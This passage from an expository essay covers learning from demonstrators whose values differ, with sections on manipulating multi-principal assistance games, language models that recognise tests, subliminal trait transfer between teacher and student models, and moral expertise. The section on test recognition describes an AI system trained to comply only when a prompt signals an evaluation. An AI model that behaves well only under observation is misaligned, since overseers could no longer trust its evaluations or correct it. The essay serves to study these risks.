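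da Silva offers no experiment or proof that this makes honest criticism the best policy, and there is a reason to doubt it. The parents disagree about how much risk to accept for a faster trip. A criticism that makes the drive faster but riskier counts as neither an improvement nor a decline, so the parent who gave it loses no reputation. The score can therefore penalise advice that is bad by both parents' standards, but not advice that favours one parent's values over the other's.

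Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, analysed such incentives mathematically. In their model, a robot watches several people and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Suppose a robot cook watches Ann and Ben each make a curry, then cooks for both using the average of their chilli levels. Ann likes level 6 and Ben likes level 2, so honest demonstrations produce a 4. If Ann makes hers at level 10, the robot will cook at level 6, exactly as she likes it. With N people, the most effective demonstration is

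N × (the level you want) − (the sum of the levels the others show).

A standard inverse reinforcement learning method has the same weakness, because it makes the robot's behaviour match the average features of the demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so computational difficulty offers little protection. How much people gain by misleading the robot depends on how far they disagree. In an earlier version of the paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated a demonstrator whose best strategy was honest when another person's preferences overlapped with its own, but not when the two cared about different things.

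Changing how the robot learns doesn't solve the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by Gibbard to methods that give every person a best demonstration whatever the others do. Any such method must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person decide, or choose at random between methods of these two kinds. In the earlier version, they specify that this holds when people care much less about the demonstration itself than about what the robot does later.

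The proposed remedy is to learn from demonstrations that matter to the people making them. Suppose Ann has to eat the curry she demonstrates, and loses a point for each level of chilli by which any meal she eats differs from the 6 she wants. For each level she exaggerates, she loses one point at every demonstration meal, but each of the robot's meals gets only half a level closer to 6. She should exaggerate only if the robot will cook more than two meals for each one she demonstrates.

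Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this result using a number β, which measures how much people care about the demonstration's own consequences relative to those of the robot's behaviour. For example, suppose a person makes a single choice whose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A dishonest demonstration loses at least β in direct reward and gains at most M from the robot's behaviour, so honesty is best whenever β exceeds M. A smaller β can still make dishonesty less common. In a vote with three voters and three options, a third of possible preferences give a voter a reason to vote dishonestly when only the result matters. That falls to a ninth if voters care equally about the direct reward from the option they vote for.

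The remedy is least effective for a robot that watches briefly and then acts for years. It also doesn't help when demonstrators give up nothing by demonstrating, as with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters who knew it learned from users got it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Orders that people place for their own dinner are therefore safer evidence than orders they place to influence someone else's dinner. The exception is when they share the other person's goal, because a deliberate demonstration can then be more informative.

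### Tests that a system can recognise

In their driving test for robots, Brown and colleagues assumed that being tested would not change a robot's behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops this assumption for AI systems such as language models. The paper's main theorem applies when the tester sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, the system may respond to clues that it is being tested, and two possible sets of values would produce the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. No test based on behaviour alone can then determine which of the two the system has.

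If every observable sequence of questions and answers is equally probable under both possibilities, so is every set of test results, and the results can't favour either one. This conclusion depends mainly on the third premise, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a limit that holds under certain conditions, not as proof that testing is useless. To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied when prompts explicitly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. Because the model was built for this purpose, it is no evidence of how common such systems are.

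Tests can still rule out many misaligned systems. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 60% chance that a system is aligned, a 30% chance that it is misaligned and will fail the tests, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned but will behave well whenever it is tested. If the system passes, the probability that it is aligned rises to about 86%. More tests of the same kind can't raise it further, because the system would pass them in both of the remaining cases.

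A system can pass tests and fail elsewhere without intending to deceive. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava, and every test includes visible guardrails. An agent that has only learned to follow guardrails will pass the tests but fall into the lava when there are no guardrails. Test results alone can't distinguish it from an agent that behaves well only because it is being tested.

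Tests are more informative when the system can't easily tell them from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much its behaviour can differ between the two:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information about whether this is a test).

The left side is the most that the probability of any kind of action can differ between the two settings. Suppose tests and ordinary use are equally common, and the system has only one clue, with which it can tell them apart correctly 60% of the time. The clue then carries about 0.02 units of information (in natural logarithms), so the probability of any kind of action can differ by at most about 20 percentage points between the settings. With no clue, the limit is zero. The same reasoning applies to people, so what Clara orders when she thinks the diner has gone home is better evidence of her tastes than what she orders at the diner's table.

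Even a small gap can matter if the action is harmful enough. A system that causes a disaster once in a thousand uses, and never in tests, would be well within the 20-point limit. Santos-Grueiro therefore argues for evidence beyond behaviour, such as a system's internal workings, but acknowledges that showing an internal feature reflects robust alignment, and not a habit that holds only in certain settings, is still an open problem.

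## What can be learned from demonstrators whose values differ?

Most people whose values differ from a vegan diner's are not trying to deceive anyone. A carnivore at the next table orders what he likes, and his order can still help the vegan because it suggests which dish contains meat.

A choice depends on both the options and the chooser's values. An observer who knows the options can infer the chooser's values, as the diner did by watching strangers choose between curry and lamb. An observer who knows the chooser's values can instead learn about the options. Suppose a vegan diner can't read a menu of two dishes, exactly one of which contains meat, and a stranger who knows the menu orders one of them. The diner should order the same dish if the stranger is a vegan and the other dish if he is a carnivore. As with political endorsements, knowing that the stranger has opposite values is as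 useful here as knowing that he shares the diner's. If the stranger is equally likely to be either, the diner can't learn from his order which dish contains meat.

An observer can also learn a lot from someone whose goals only partly match their own. In the treasure hunt that Ying and colleagues designed, a player heading for a different chest might still lead the participant to the right amulet. Their model calculates the value of watching for each goal the other player might have, then averages these values, weighted by how likely each goal is. For example, suppose the diner loses 2 points to delay by watching another guest. Watching saves the diner 6 points of searching if the guest also wants a main course, and nothing if the guest wants a dessert. The diner should watch only if the chance that the guest wants a main course is above 1/3.

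Participants adjusted how long they watched in much the same way. On one map, the participant and the other player both needed a blue amulet, whichever of two chests the player was after. Participants watched for 2.9 steps on average, about until the player's turn revealed which wizard it was heading for. When Ying and colleagues added two more blue wizards, participants watched for 7 steps. On another map, they stopped after about 4 steps, once the player had turned towards a chest and there was nothing more to learn by watching.

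### Doing the opposite

The vegan who orders whatever the carnivore doesn't is using reversed imitation. This works well with two options and opposed preferences, but much less well with a longer menu. On the earlier menu of four dishes, worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points to the diner, suppose a demonstrator with exactly opposite tastes orders the dish worth 2. A diner who avoids that dish and picks at random from the rest gets 6 points on average, compared with 5 for picking at random from all four. A diner who copied an aligned demonstrator would get the dish worth 10.

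In general, if k dishes are worth m on average and the worst is worth w, avoiding the worst raises the average by

(m − w)/(k − 1).

With ten dishes that average 5 and a worst dish worth 2, avoiding the worst dish gains the diner only a third of a point. Avoiding what the demonstrator orders can also leave the diner worse off if their tastes are not exactly opposite. If they share a favourite, avoiding it on the four-dish menu leaves dishes that average 3.3.

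Blum, Naggita and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in *Revealing Positive and Negative Role Models to Help People Make Good Decisions*. In their model, each student copies one of the role models they know, and a school can reveal whether a few of those role models are good or bad to copy. A student who learns that one is good copies that one. A student who learns only that one is bad picks at random from the others. A student who knows two good role models and three bad ones starts with a 0.40 chance of copying a good one. That chance rises to 0.50 after the school reveals one bad role model, 0.67 after two and 1 after all three, whereas revealing a single good one would raise it to 1.

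Each warning about the same student's role models is therefore worth more than the last, which makes it hard for the school to choose which role models to reveal. A simple method is to keep revealing whichever one helps most at that moment. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible result if the school reveals only good role models, but less than 17% in some cases with 100 students if it can also reveal bad ones. In this analysis, each role model is either good for every student or bad for every student, so the results don't cover one who is good for some and bad for others.

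A diner could learn much more from an opposed demonstrator by watching a series of choices than by watching one. If the kitchen runs out of each dish after the demonstrator orders it, he will work down his own ranking, and the last dish left will be the diner's favourite. This works only if his whole ranking is the reverse of the diner's. A carnivore and a vegan disagree about steak, but neither wants burnt toast, so the last dish left may well be the toast rather than the diner's favourite.

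### Similar but unequal payoffs

Few people have exactly the diner's tastes or exactly the opposite ones. Witt and colleagues studied learning from people whose payoffs were similar but not equal. Participants played in groups of four, and each had 14 clicks to search a grid of 121 tiles for high rewards. They were to imagine themselves as scientists collecting salt from alien oceans, each interested in a different salt. Neighbouring tiles had similar rewards. The correlation between any two players' grids was about 0.6, so a good area for one player was usually good for the others, but their best tiles differed.

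The researchers compared four models of how players choose tiles. In the first, players learned only from their own clicks. In the second, they were more likely to choose a tile that others had just chosen. In the third, they raised their value for a tile if someone else had done better there than they expected. In the fourth, called Social Generalization, they used both their own results and other players' to estimate the rewards of nearby tiles too, but treated other players' results as noisier.

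This model treats someone else's result as noisier than the learner's own, adding an amount s to the variance of the noise. Suppose a learner starts with a variance of 1 for a tile's reward, and its own results contain almost no noise. A single result of its own then moves its estimate almost all the way to that result, while a single result from someone else moves it only 1/(1 + s) of the way. When Witt and colleagues simulated populations in which the best learners left the most descendants, Social Generalization always became the dominant strategy, and s settled at about 3.2, which gives another player's result a weight of 24%.

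Social Generalization also described people best. In the first experiment, with 128 participants, it had a 0.98 probability of being the best-fitting model for the population. When someone else found a high reward, participants became more likely to click that tile, but the increase was about twice as large for the tiles next to it. Only Social Generalization predicted this. In another experiment, 132 people alternated between playing alone and seeing the others' grids, and scored higher when they could see the grids.

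People still used one another's results too little. Among those whom the model fitted best, s averaged 12.55, which gives another player's result a weight of 7%, and those who gave more weight to others scored higher. The researchers also reran the first experiment with the same instructions but a correlation of only 0.1 between players' grids. The model in which players learn alone then described the 156 participants best, with a probability of 0.999. So people seem to stop using others' results when those results have little bearing on their own. In simulations, Social Generalization remained the best strategy down to a correlation of about 0.2. Whether people can use negatively correlated payoffs is an open question.

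The drawback of treating a difference in taste as noise is that noise averages out over repeated observations and a difference in taste does not. If Clara enjoys the curry on ten evenings, the diner can be surer of her taste, but it is no closer to the diner's own. This hardly matters in a game of 14 clicks, but it would matter over years of dinners with the same person.

Participants in the experiments also didn't need to infer anyone's preferences, because they saw the others' rewards as well as their choices. A diner usually sees only what other people order. In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) designed an algorithm for this harder case, where some of the agents it observes may be irrelevant or misleading. The algorithm uses how well another agent's choices fit what the learner has discovered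 for itself as evidence of alignment. It also uses the consistency of those choices as evidence of competence, since an agent that keeps choosing the same option probably has a reason. Consistency matters more early on, when the learner has little experience to compare with others' choices. But a committed carnivore is as consistent as a committed vegan, so consistency alone can't show whom to copy. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that their algorithm eventually converges on the learner's best policy.

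### Similar people or the whole crowd?

With many demonstrators, the diner can follow the person whose tastes seem closest, average the opinions of a few similar people, or go with the whole crowd. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) describes such strategies with two numbers, k for how many of the most similar people to consult and ρ for how strongly to weight their opinions by similarity. If k is 1, the diner follows the closest match, and if k includes everyone and ρ is 0, the diner takes a plain average.

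Analytis and colleagues illustrate the choice with Sofia, who has to pick between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. She and her friends have all rated three other films.

| Film | John | Linda | Bob | Mary | Lou | Sofia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superman* | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| *Spiderman* | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *X-Men* | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| *Batman* | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | ? |
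| *Fantastic Four* | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | ? |

Bob's ratings match Sofia's exactly on the first three films, and he slightly prefers *Fantastic Four*. Lou's ratings have a correlation of −1 with hers, and he prefers *Batman*, so choosing against his preference also leads to *Fantastic Four*. But the friends' average rating is 3.2 for *Batman* and 2.6 for *Fantastic Four*. Averaging only the ratings of Bob and Linda, who both have tastes close to Sofia's, still favours *Batman*.

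Sofia has little reason to trust her match with Bob, because three films can be ranked in only six ways. If all five friends had ranked them at random, there would still be a 60% chance that at least one matched Sofia's ranking. The evidence that Lou's tastes are opposite to hers is just as weak.

Sofia can also use her friends' ratings to learn about the films instead of about her friends. Across the five friends, ratings of *Batman* and *Spiderman* correlate at 0.85, and ratings of *Fantastic Four* and *Superman* at 0.76. Sofia liked *Spiderman* more than *Superman*, so she will probably prefer *Batman* to *Fantastic Four*. Her friends don't have to share her tastes for this to work. Mary disliked both *Spiderman* and *Batman*, which helps show that the two films are alike. Similarly, a vegan could learn that two unfamiliar dishes are alike from seeing the same people order both.

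In their simulations with joke ratings, Analytis and colleagues found that the best strategy depended on how many jokes a person had already rated. People with little experience did better by following the crowd, because they couldn't tell accurately who was similar to them. Those with more experience could do better by relying mostly on similar people. The point at which switching became worthwhile varied a great deal. People with unusual tastes, and people who resembled some others much more than the rest, gained most from finding similar others. People with mainstream tastes whose similarity to others varied little could not do better than following the crowd, even with a lot of experience.

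The crowd's average predicts well partly because individual quirks cancel out. If every two people's ratings correlated at 0.11, the average level in the joke data, the average of ten people's ratings would correlate with the diner's at 0.25, and the average of a hundred people's at 0.32. A similar person can do better, but the diner has to find that person first. If two unrelated people had rated the same dozen jokes, the measured correlation between their ratings would typically be off by about 0.3, so several of a hundred strangers would look like good matches by chance.

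### Teachers with one underlying taste

Averaging can also work for behaviour. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each teacher's reward function is a noisy version of a single underlying one. If w* is the list of weights that the underlying reward function gives to each feature of an option, teacher i has the weights

wᵢ = w* + noise.

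Each teacher does what is best according to their own weights. The learner watches them all and tries to do well under w*, which it never sees.

Suppose the features are spice and crunch, and the underlying taste gives 1 point for each unit of either. A balanced dish has half a unit of each and is worth 1 point. A spicy but soggy dish has 1 unit of spice and −0.5 units of crunch, so it is worth 0.5 points. A crunchy but bland dish, with the numbers reversed, is also worth 0.5. If teachers' weights vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 93% of them order the balanced dish. Copying a random teacher is worth 0.96 points on average by the underlying taste, almost as good as always ordering the balanced dish.

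A learner can match this result without copying any one teacher. It only has to get the same average amount of each feature, such as spice, as the teachers do. Rewards here are weighted sums of features, so behaviors with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Two standard inverse reinforcement learning methods match these averages. But even for a single choice described by two features, the proof requires about 53,000 teachers to be 95% sure of coming within 0.1 points of copying a random one, although fewer may be enough in practice.

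Adding more teachers can't close the remaining gap, because some of the orders being averaged are wrong according to the underlying taste. With a standard deviation of 1, about 35% of teachers order the balanced dish and 32% order each of the others, so matching the average scores only 0.68 points. With a standard deviation of 2, only 21% order the balanced dish, making it the least popular, although it is still the best according to the underlying taste.

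A learner can sometimes do better by inferring the underlying weights that would produce the orders it sees. If 39% of people order the spicy dish, 39% the crunchy one and 21% the balanced one, an underlying liking for both spice and crunch could explain the split. Noothigattu and colleagues tested a method of this kind on simulated groups of 500 teachers. The method found the best option nearly every time across a wide range of conditions, including many where choosing the most popular option almost always failed. However, it applies to one-off choices and assumes the noise has a known, bell-shaped distribution.

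Even unlimited data may not reveal the best option. Suppose there is just enough noise that exactly a third of teachers order each dish. Noothigattu and colleagues add two more features, such as salt and smokiness, and arrange them so that a different dish has the balanced combination. If the teachers' underlying taste is for salt and smokiness instead of spice and crunch, that dish is best, but their orders still split into equal thirds. A learner who saw the orders of infinitely many teachers could not tell which taste they shared. The paper proves that, in a case like this, no method can be guaranteed to do better than copying a random teacher.

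The result depends on the teachers' differences being noise around something the learner also wants. If most teachers share a fault, their average includes it. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that learning from people whose values do not centre on a reasonable moral system could lead to undesirable behaviour.

### Scoring demonstrators by group results

A learner that knows which outcomes it wants can select demonstrators by their effects, without working out what they value. *Who to imitate* proposes this for training AI systems on records of human groups, such as drivers in traffic, and *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full method. Someone first scores each group, for example by counting accidents. The method then estimates each person's Exchange Value, which is the average change in score that would result if that person replaced a randomly chosen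 member of a group.

For example, suppose four drivers share the road in pairs. Ann, Ben and Cat drive carefully, and any two of them have no accidents. Any pair that includes Dan has three. Pairs with Dan average three accidents and pairs without him average none, so his Exchange Value is −3. Pairs with Ann average one accident, because one of her three possible partners is Dan, while pairs without her average two. Her Exchange Value is +1, as are Ben's and Cat's.

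The learner then imitates only people whose Exchange Value is above a chosen threshold. This is better than throwing out every record that contains an accident, which would also discard Ann's driving whenever she shared the road with Dan. Those records may best show how a careful driver deals with a reckless one. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that in several test environments, including battles in the computer game StarCraft, their method did better than imitating everyone or selecting groups by their scores.

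Economists usually divide credit within a group using Shapley values, which compare groups of different sizes. This doesn't work for football, where a team always fields 11 players, so Exchange Values compare only groups of the same size. Real records rarely include every possible group, so the method can cluster people who seem to have similar effects. If people get a new anonymous label each time they appear, as in some records, it can use their behaviour to cluster them.

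The scores can mislead if people don't end up in groups at random. A careful driver who always works on icy roads would have more accidents than a reckless one who drives only in summer. The method also depends on choosing the right score. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a score may cover only part of what matters, such as safety, with the rest learned by imitation. A driver who avoids accidents but never lets anyone merge would have a high Exchange Value, so the learner would copy both habits.

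### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

A learner that copies only the useful parts of a misaligned demonstrator's behaviour can still pick up some of its values. The evidence comes from language models, AI systems that learn to predict text. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student could acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning (described in Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*).

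In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues offered a partial explanation. A model's behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts from their starting values. If teacher and student started with the same weights, training the student to reproduce the numbers the teacher generated also tends to move its other behaviour towards the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started from different weights.

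Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect can also occur without shared starting weights. They trained teachers to prefer certain animals, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from a model without this preference training. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control to name the animal, and by how much the typical student in that group exceeded its own control. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 5% of students in that group.

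| How teacher and student differed | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of original training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

These results come from Pythia, a family of small language models, except for the last row, which pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo. Among different Pythia models, the effect was much stronger when teacher and student shared starting weights, and the strongest transfers often needed so much training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text. But among OLMo models trained on different text, 37% of students exceeded every control whether or not teacher and student shared starting weights. In both families, the effect was much stronger when teacher and student were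 the same model, so the risk from number lists still seems greatest in that case.

This transfer may be harder to contain with another common training method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The researchers had screened the text for references to bears, but the teacher still supplied probabilities for animal names. Excluding those names from the training signal greatly reduced the effect.

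How a trait gets into a list of numbers is still uncertain. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's replies, then replaced all the numbers in another set of replies with random ones drawn at those frequencies. These artificial lists produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models but only 5 to 36% in four OLMo models, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in the OLMo models. A filter that checks one reply at a time is unlikely to detect a slight excess of certain numbers across thousands of replies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student picks up a direction in the teacher's internal activity that shifts behaviour towards the trait.

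The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when its instructions began with the same standard sentence as in training, but in only 13% when that sentence was missing. They also found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's weights instead of training a small add-on (LoRA). Tang and colleagues did get transfer when adjusting all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect is not always an artefact of the add-on.

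A teacher may not have to provide any text or word probabilities to pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own answers, which another model scores. The paper reports that the student can pick up a hidden trait of the scoring model through these scores.

Tang and colleagues' experiments show that testing a teacher's preferences is not enough to predict what it will pass on. The researchers taught teachers to prefer bears, putting the statements about bears at either the start or the end of each training document. Both groups of teachers acquired about the same preference, but students acquired much less of it from teachers trained with the statements at the start. Anyone who wants to know what a student might pick up should therefore examine what the teacher learned from, as well as what it says and does. Nearly all of the experiments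 concern preferences for animals, with a few on trees and colours, so they don't show how easily more serious traits would spread.

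## Is agreement with one's own values the right test in moral matters?

So far, a demonstrator has counted as misaligned whenever their values differed from the observer's, and the observer's own values have been taken as given. This is reasonable if the diner avoids meat because they dislike it, since the right order is whatever they will enjoy, and nobody else's taste can show that theirs is mistaken. But suppose the diner avoids meat because they think killing animals for food is wrong, and they want to act rightly even if that means giving up some of their present opinions. A stranger who disagrees may then have noticed something the diner has missed.

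Shared values make a demonstrator worth copying when a diner wants an enjoyable meal. If the diner wants to act rightly, shared values are only evidence that the demonstrator judges well, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the diner judges.

### How much agreement shows

Suppose every moral question has two possible answers, one of them right. The diner meets a demonstrator who is equally likely to be a good judge, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 50% of the time. The diner is right with probability r, the demonstrator with probability d, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

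P(agree) = d × r + (1 − d) × (1 − r).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the demonstrator is a good judge.

| How often the diner is right | Chance that a good judge agrees | Chance that a poor judge agrees | P(good judge) after one agreement | After ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.997 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
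| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The top row describes the diner who only wants to enjoy the meal, because their own taste determines which answer is right. They can still misjudge what they will like, but they will discover the mistake when they eat the dish.

In the bottom row, the diner is wrong more often than right. A good judge would usually disagree with them, so agreement counts against the demonstrator. Such a diner is plausible, since a person who grew up in a slave-owning society might well do worse than chance on questions about what slaves deserve.

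But the diner doesn't know which row they are in. If they are right 30% of the time but believe they are right 80% of the time, ten agreements will make them 98% sure that the demonstrator is a good judge, when they should be 2% sure. More agreement makes this mistake worse. If they also project their own values onto other people, they will see more agreement than there is.

Agreement may not reveal the diner's own reliability either. Suppose the diner is right either 80% or 20% of the time and the demonstrator either 90% or 10%, with every combination equally likely. A long run of agreement would make it almost certain that both are good judges or both are bad, but the chance that the demonstrator is a good judge would stay at 0.50.

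People also share mistakes. Suppose that on half of all questions, the diner and the demonstrator both repeat what the same teacher told them. They then agree on those questions whether or not the demonstrator is a good judge. If the diner is right 80% of the time on the other questions, one agreement raises the probability that the demonstrator is a good judge to only 0.54, rather than the 0.60 calculated without a shared teacher.

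### The credentials problem

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can recognise an expert, and contrasts the novice with a scientist assessing colleagues. The scientist can compare a colleague's claims with their own views, or with those of other scientists they have already checked in this way, much as the diner judged Clara through Amir. The novice has no opinions in the field that they trust enough to use.

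Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that novices can use to judge experts: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree, what credentials they have, whether they have an interest in the answer, and how often they have been right before. An expert's track record may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know.

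Later events don't seem to show whether a moral claim was right. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath compares moral experts with weather forecasters. You can tell which forecaster is reliable by going outside, and which cobbler is good by wearing the shoes. But if a utilitarian such as Peter Singer and a Kantian such as Christine Korsgaard give different answers, you seem to have only your own moral judgement to decide between them, and that is not an independent check.

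A person with poor moral judgement will pick advisers who share it, as Pierson pointed out to McGrath. Philosophers call this the credentials problem: recognising a moral expert takes the same good judgement that would make the expert unnecessary. Choosing a navigator doesn't raise this problem, because even a person with no sense of direction can see who arrives.

The table suggests that the problem is serious but not quite so simple. A diner who is right 60% of the time will agree with a good judge on 58% of questions and with a poor one on 50%. With a little over 400 questions, the diner could tell the two apart about 95% of the time. By then following the good judge, the diner could be right 90% of the time instead of 60%. A diner who was right 80% of the time would need only about 40 questions. So an observer can identify a much better judge than itself, as long as it does better than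 chance and its errors are independent of the other person's. But few people know an acquaintance's views on 400 moral questions, and fewer still have reason to think that their errors are independent.

### Opponents who disagree about everything nearby

A fair-minded diner might give an opponent's opinion the same weight as their own. Philosophers who defend this "equal weight" view have a good argument against favouring yourself. If you assume in every disagreement that you are probably right, you will eventually conclude that you are the better judge, merely because the other person kept disagreeing with you. Scoring people by their agreement with you has the same flaw, since nobody can score higher than you do.

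The view requires you to give another person's opinion the same weight as your own only if that person is your peer, someone you would expect to be as likely as you to be right if you disagreed. You have to form that expectation without using your reasoning about the disputed question. This is easy when two friends get different answers to a sum, because each can judge the other by their past record at arithmetic.

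The ethics of eating meat is a much harder case. Suppose the diner's neighbour sees nothing wrong with it, and also disagrees with the diner about hunting, animal experiments and whether animals have rights. If the diner sets aside only their own reasoning about meat, they still hold their opinions on those other questions, and judged by those opinions the neighbour is usually wrong. The diner therefore doesn't regard the neighbour as a peer on this subject.

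The effect on the diner's confidence can be large. Suppose the diner thinks they are right 80% of the time. If they think the same of the neighbour, a disagreement should leave them 50% sure of their answer. If they think the neighbour is right only 20% of the time, the same disagreement should make them 94% sure, because the neighbour's opposition now counts in favour of the diner's answer. The neighbour can do the same calculation and become just as sure of the opposite answer.

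Perhaps the diner should set aside all the related issues when judging the neighbour. Defenders of the view reply that this would remove so much of the diner's moral outlook that no definite opinion of the neighbour's judgement would remain. Even if they are right, that doesn't make the diner's extra confidence well founded, because judging the neighbour by these issues would hide any mistake that runs through the diner's views on all of them. A friend who shares most of the diner's outlook and still disagrees about meat is more likely to change the diner's mind, since the diner already has reason to trust that friend's judgement.

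McGrath draws a more sceptical conclusion from moral disagreement. Sherman (2014) challenges her arguments in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, taking them to imply that people can't regard their own judgement on controversial questions as more credible than their opponents'.

### Evidence that relies less on the observer's opinion

An observer could start with questions that nearly everyone can answer, such as whether it is wrong to torture babies for fun. The observer is presumably right about these nearly 100% of the time. Since almost everyone else also gives the right answer, these questions can rule out a terrible adviser but can't identify a good one.

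Questions that people once disputed and have since settled are more useful. Jeremy Bentham argued early on that animal suffering matters, and John Stuart Mill was an early supporter of women's rights. McGrath accepts that a good record on such issues would count in favour of the utilitarian tradition to which both belonged, but adds that one would have to compare it with the records of Kantians and others. We may also remember only the reformers' successes. And anyone judging these records still relies on present-day moral opinion, which could be wrong.

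McGrath suggests a similar test on a smaller scale. If you have usually come round to a friend's view after disagreeing and thinking it over, you have some reason to think the friend is right where you still disagree. This is better than counting agreements because it can show that the friend's judgment was better than yours at the time. The test works only if reflection tends to improve your opinions, and it fails if the friend is simply persuasive.

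The results of acting on moral advice may also provide some feedback. McGrath mentions unrest as possible evidence that a society is unjust. But people usually have to interpret such results morally before they can learn from them. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* proposes that people come to rely less on a way of making moral decisions after concluding that it led them to do something wrong. Someone who thinks a cruel outcome was deserved would instead come to rely more on the way of deciding that led to it.

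Consistency is easier to check. The diner can notice that an adviser condemns lying and then recommends a lie, without first deciding whether lying is wrong. The two judgments can't both be right unless the cases differ in a relevant way. But a thoroughly consistent adviser may still be wrong. Singer and Korsgaard both have systematic theories, and they can't both be right where those theories conflict. Hypocrisy is weaker evidence against an adviser than inconsistency is. McGrath points out that doctors who smoke outside the hospital still know that smoking is harmful.

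Whether several advisers agree doesn't depend on the observer's own view of the question. If two people who are each right 70% of the time independently reach the same answer, that answer has an 84% chance of being right. If one follows the other, the chance stays at 70%. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to share the first one's belief when it is true than when it is false. The agreement of a guru's thousand devoted followers therefore adds no evidence to the guru's word. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. One possible exception is a follower who chose the guru carefully, since that choice may itself be evidence.

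Shared culture is a problem even when nobody follows anyone else. When the teachers' values were noisy versions of a common standard, averaging them removed the noise but not a fault they all shared. Moral philosophers have not converged on much either. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, who disagreed about what moral expertise consists of. The vast majority believed that it exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but philosophers have an interest in that conclusion.

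Such interests are useful to check because the observer can do so without taking a view on the moral question. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Likewise, a diner might discount a defence of eating meat from someone who owns shares in a meat company. Checking interests helps with bias on one side, but not with a mistake that everyone has an interest in making. For example, most people who eat meat would like it to be permissible.

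The remaining possibility is to judge advisers by the quality of their reasons. Singer has suggested that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would nearly qualify, and that professors who meet all five conditions still disagree with one another. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) argues that expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. This higher standard rules out many poor advisers, but a novice could not apply it without knowing which theory is correct.

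Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from how a debate goes, for example if one expert answers every objection and the other can't. But debating skill can also make one expert look better, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* expresses more doubt that novices can settle which expert to believe. Novices can often follow moral arguments more easily than arguments in physics. If someone with different values shows that the diner's reason for sparing pigs applies equally to fish, the diner can examine the argument and learn from it without trusting that person or knowing whether they are an expert.

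### Whether there is anything to get right

All of this assumes that moral questions have right answers. Moral realists hold that they do, and that the answers don't depend on what anyone thinks. On this view r is a fact about the diner, like a forecaster's success rate, even if nobody can measure it.

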